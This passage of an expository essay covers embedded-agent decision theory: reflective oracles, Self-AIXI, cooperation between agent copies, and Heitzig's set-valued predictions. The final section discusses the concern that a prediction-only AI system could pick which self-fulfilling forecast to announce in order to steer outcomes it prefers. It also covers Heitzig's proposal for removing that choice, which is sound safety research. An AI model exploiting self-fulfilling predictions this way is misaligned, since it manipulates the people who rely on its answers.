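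Fallenstein and colleagues proved that one oracle can satisfy the rules for every program at once when programs have two possible outputs, and Wyeth and colleagues prove it for any finite number of outputs. Their proof considers every way of assigning probabilities to the oracle's answers and to the programs' outputs. For each assignment, the rules determine which assignments are acceptable responses to it. A theorem by Ky Fan guarantees that at least one assignment is an acceptable response to itself, and that assignment describes a reflective oracle. The theorem applies only if any mixture of two acceptable responses is also acceptable, which is why the oracle must be allowed to answer at random when the probability is exactly p.

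No ordinary program can compute a reflective oracle's answers. If one could, a do-the-opposite program could run the same computation and contradict its answers without any randomness. However, some reflective oracles are limit-computable, meaning that a program can produce successive estimates that approach the right values. Nobody can tell how close the current estimate is, so this would not be much help to an agent with a deadline.

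### Predicting later actions instead of planning them

AIXI, an idealised agent that Marcus Hutter proposed in 2000, gives some probability to every computable environment, and more to simpler ones. It chooses by planning, which means considering each action it could take, each observation that could follow, each action it could take after that, and so on. With two possible actions and two possible observations per step, there are more than a million ten-step sequences.

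Self-AIXI, which Elliot Catt and colleagues proposed in 2023, replaces this planning with self-prediction. It assigns probabilities to the policies it might be following and updates them as it observes its own actions. For each available action, it calculates the total reward it expects from taking that action and then behaving as it predicts it will. It takes the action with the highest total.

Suppose such an agent can stay outside a room and receive 4, or enter and then choose between 10 and nothing. If it gives itself a 90% chance of taking the 10, it expects 9 from entering, so it enters. At 30%, it expects only 3, so it stays outside and gets no evidence about what it would have done in the room.

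The agent uses self-prediction only for its later actions, so it still compares every action it could take now, however unlikely it thinks that action is.

An agent's predictions of its own actions will reliably become accurate only if its actual policy is among the policies it considers. Game theorists call this kind of condition a grain of truth. It is hard to satisfy because the agent's policy depends on which policies it considers. If a designer adds the missing policy to the list, the agent's calculations change, and it may then follow another policy that isn't on the list.

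Wyeth and colleagues solve this by including every policy that a program with access to a given reflective oracle can follow. They prove that one policy in this set is a mixture that gives some weight to all the others. Self-AIXI can use that mixture to predict its own actions, and the resulting policy is also in the set. The result still holds if the environment has access to the same oracle. Catt and colleagues had assumed that such a set existed without constructing one.

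This shows that the agent can have consistent beliefs about its own policy, but not that it will choose well. The conclusion that Self-AIXI eventually acts like AIXI requires a further assumption, roughly that an unusual action would not lead to situations where the agent's predicted behaviour falls much further short of the best possible behaviour. Wyeth and colleagues do not prove this assumption and call it slightly unnatural.

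They also found that a detail of the definition determines whether Self-AIXI follows causal or evidential decision theory. The agent can treat an action it is considering as evidence about which policy it is following, and therefore about what it will do later. Suppose it can save or spend on each of two days, and thinks it is equally likely to be a consistent saver or a consistent spender. Saving on both days pays 10, saving only on the first pays nothing, and spending on the first pays 6 whatever it does on the second.

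If the agent treats saving today as evidence that it is a saver, it expects to save tomorrow too, so saving is worth 10 and it saves. If it keeps its original probabilities, saving is worth 5 and it spends. One equation in the 2023 paper leaves out the update on the agent's own action, which would make Self-AIXI a kind of causal decision theorist for one step. Wyeth and colleagues think this was probably unintended, because it conflicts with the rest of that paper, and they use the evidential version.

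### Predicting oneself as part of a universe

Self-AIXI has separate beliefs about its policy and its environment, so it learns nothing about other agents from its own actions. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) combines these beliefs. Its agents consider hypotheses about whole universes, and each hypothesis gives probabilities for the agent's actions as well as its observations. If the universe may contain a copy of the agent, the agent's own action is evidence about what the copy will do. The paper has the agents follow a form of evidential decision theory, partly because it allows this reasoning and partly because it suits current AI models, which estimate conditional probabilities.

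The main results depend on two assumptions. The first is a grain of truth, which here means that the agent's beliefs give some weight to the actual universe, including the agent itself. The second, which the paper calls a grain of uncertainty, is that the agent gives every finite history a positive probability, even those containing actions the agent will never take. Without the second assumption, evaluating those actions would require dividing by zero.

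Given a grain of truth, Meulemans and colleagues prove that the agent's predictions of its own actions and observations approach the true probabilities. An agent with a deterministic policy therefore becomes increasingly confident about what it will do. But the grain of uncertainty keeps it from becoming completely certain at any finite time, so it can still evaluate the alternatives. This is compatible with the weak version of the thesis that deliberation crowds out prediction, but not with the strong version.

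Suppose every universe the agent considers is deterministic. For each possible action, the agent calculates the expected reward across only the universes in which it takes that action. It then takes the action with the highest expected reward. According to Meulemans and colleagues, the agent acts as if its action decided which universe it lives in, even though the actual universe contained that action all along.

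Some of these agents plan a fixed number of steps ahead and rely on self-prediction after that. Meulemans and colleagues need much the same extra assumption as Catt's group to show that these agents approach the best long-term behaviour, and they report that this assumption fails for a standard prior that favours simpler universes. They can drop the assumption if the agent plans further and further ahead and its calculation errors shrink to zero. So the guarantee that the agent chooses well, judged by its own beliefs, still depends on planning.

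The paper uses either a reflective oracle or a new device, the reflective universal inductor, to provide a grain of truth for a large class of universes. Agents can query the inductor about the next output of a mixture of programs, all of which can query it too. Unlike a reflective oracle, the inductor does not redistribute the probability that a program never stops. But all agents that use it must have the same prior, and each can make only a limited number of queries per action, so it cannot plan over an infinite future.

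### How two copies come to cooperate

Meulemans and colleagues apply their theory to two identical agents that play a repeated prisoner's dilemma and care only about the current round. The payoffs are the same as in Soares and Fallenstein's game with an imperfect copy. Each agent gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, it gets 3 and the other gets 0. Neither agent knows that the other is a copy, but each starts with a probability α that it is, and otherwise assumes that the other's policy was drawn independently from the same prior.

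Let β be the agent's current probability that the other is a copy, and let c be the probability that an independently drawn policy with the same record so far would cooperate in this round. The expected payoffs are:

EU(cooperate) = 2β + 2(1 − β)c

EU(defect) = 1 + 2(1 − β)c

The terms containing c are the same, so the agent cooperates when β is above one half. Since the agents really are copies, their choices always match, and each match is evidence that they are copies.

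Suppose α is 0.1 and half of the policies in the prior, by weight, would defect in the first round. A quarter would defect in the first two rounds, an eighth in the first three and a sixteenth in the first four. After k rounds of mutual defection, the probability that the other is a copy is

β = α / (α + (1 − α) × m)

where m is the share of policies that would have defected in all k rounds. This gives 0.47 after three rounds and 0.64 after four. The agents therefore defect four times and then cooperate for ever.

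If a fifth of the policies in the prior always defect, m never falls below 0.2, so β never rises above about 0.36. The agents then defect forever, although each becomes nearly certain of what both will do. Two pairs of agents can therefore both come to predict accurately while one pair earns twice as much per round as the other. Meulemans and colleagues argue from simplicity for a high α, because describing two copies takes about half as much information as describing two different agents. This gives a reason to expect copies, but the outcome still depends on the prior.

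They call the outcome in both cases an approximate subjective embedded equilibrium, in which each agent chooses the best action according to its own beliefs, and those beliefs are nearly correct about what actually happens. They prove that in repeated games, agents that satisfy their two assumptions always reach such an equilibrium. Mutual cooperation in a single round can be such an equilibrium. It is not a Nash equilibrium, the standard solution in game theory, because either player would gain by defecting if the other's action stayed the same.

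An agent can also cooperate because of a false belief about causes. In another example, the agent thinks its environment may copy its action, and becomes confident of this in the same way. It also ends up cooperating, but it believes its cooperation causes the other player to cooperate. Its predictions about what will happen are correct, so experience doesn't correct this belief.

### Accurate predictions and bad actions

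An agent that accurately predicts what actually happens may still have badly wrong beliefs about actions it doesn't take. Meulemans and colleagues prove that for any environment and any set of deterministic policies, there are beliefs that make those policies a subjective embedded equilibrium. This holds in their general setting, where the agents may not know in advance what reward an action would bring.

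Suppose an agent in the 5-or-10 universe believes that it will output 5 and be paid 5, and that outputting 10 would pay nothing. It outputs 5, so both predictions are correct, and it never finds out that it was wrong about the 10. The agent in the five-and-ten problem reaches the same harmful belief through a spurious proof, but here a suitable prior is enough. Meulemans and colleagues conclude that agents need robust exploration to correct such beliefs, because the ordinary value of information may not be enough to make them try an action they expect to be disastrous.

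Reflective oracles don't remove the problem of choosing between consistent predictions either. Suppose a program asks a reflective oracle whether the program is more likely than not to return 1, then returns 1 if the answer is yes and 0 if it is no. The definition of a reflective oracle allows the probability of a 1 to be 0, 1/2 or 1. If the payoff is 10 for returning 1 and 0 for returning 0, the program's payoff depends on which oracle it consults.

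### Reporting a set of predictions

*Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles via Lattice Theory* (Heitzig, 2026) examines the same problem for a predictor that answers other people's questions. For example, a founder asks how likely her startup is to succeed. Her investors will also see the answer, which will affect how much money they provide and how hard everyone works. If the predictor announces 0.1, 0.8 or 0.9, that number becomes the true probability, so the predictor influences the startup's future by choosing which one to announce. Heitzig is concerned that an AI system designed only to make predictions could learn to use this choice to bring about outcomes it prefers.

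Some researchers have proposed asking such a system only counterfactual questions, such as how likely success would be if nobody learned the answer. Heitzig objects that this describes the wrong situation, because the person asking will read the answer. In the example, the startup's chance of success is 0.4 if no prediction is announced. Announcing 0.4 would lower the chance to about 0.31, and announcing 0.31 would lower it to about 0.23. Repeating this would eventually bring the chance down to 0.1.

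Heitzig proposes that the predictor report a set of probabilities instead of a single one. It would not be enough to require that the true probability, once the set is public, belong to the set. The sets {0.1} and {0.9} both meet that condition, so the predictor would still have to choose, and the uninformative set of all probabilities from 0 to 1 always meets it. Heitzig therefore uses a stricter condition. Let f(D) be the probability of success if people act on a set D. A set C is strongly self-consistent if

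C = { f(D) : D is a subset of C }

People who receive C may narrow it to any subset and act on that subset. Under this condition, whatever they do leads to a probability in C, and every probability in C results from some choice of subset.

The predictor then reports the smallest set that meets the condition. Such a set always exists by the Knaster–Tarski theorem, which covers operations that never give a smaller set when applied to a larger one. In the example, the empty set stands for no answer and is a subset of every C, so C must contain 0.4. It must then contain 0.31, because acting on 0.4 results in 0.31, and so on. If the answer does not affect the event, the smallest set contains only the ordinary probability.

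For simplicity, the predictor can be restricted to reporting intervals. Suppose that announcing a higher number never lowers the chance of success, that small changes in the number have small effects, and that the reaction to an interval always falls within the range of reactions to the numbers in it. Heitzig proves that the predictor's answer is then the interval between the probability without an announcement and the probability that repeated announcements would lead to. For the startup, this is 0.1 to 0.4. The founder would not learn that an announcement of 0.9 would also have come true.

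Heitzig offers a variant in which the prediction must include every self-consistent single number. In the paper's detailed version of the example, this variant gives the interval from 0.1 to 0.9. Neither rule leaves the predictor any choice, but someone still has to choose between them, and Heitzig leaves open which is better.

An agent that predicts its own action does not need to be neutral in this way. In the example with the friend, you can announce 1 because that prediction leads to the best day. Announcing it amounts to making the decision, as in Ismael's account. But you can select the best prediction only because you know how your friend would react to each one, including those you won't announce. Heitzig assumes that the predictor has this kind of information about every possible answer. He lists how to obtain it as an open question, since only the answer given can be checked against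 what happens.
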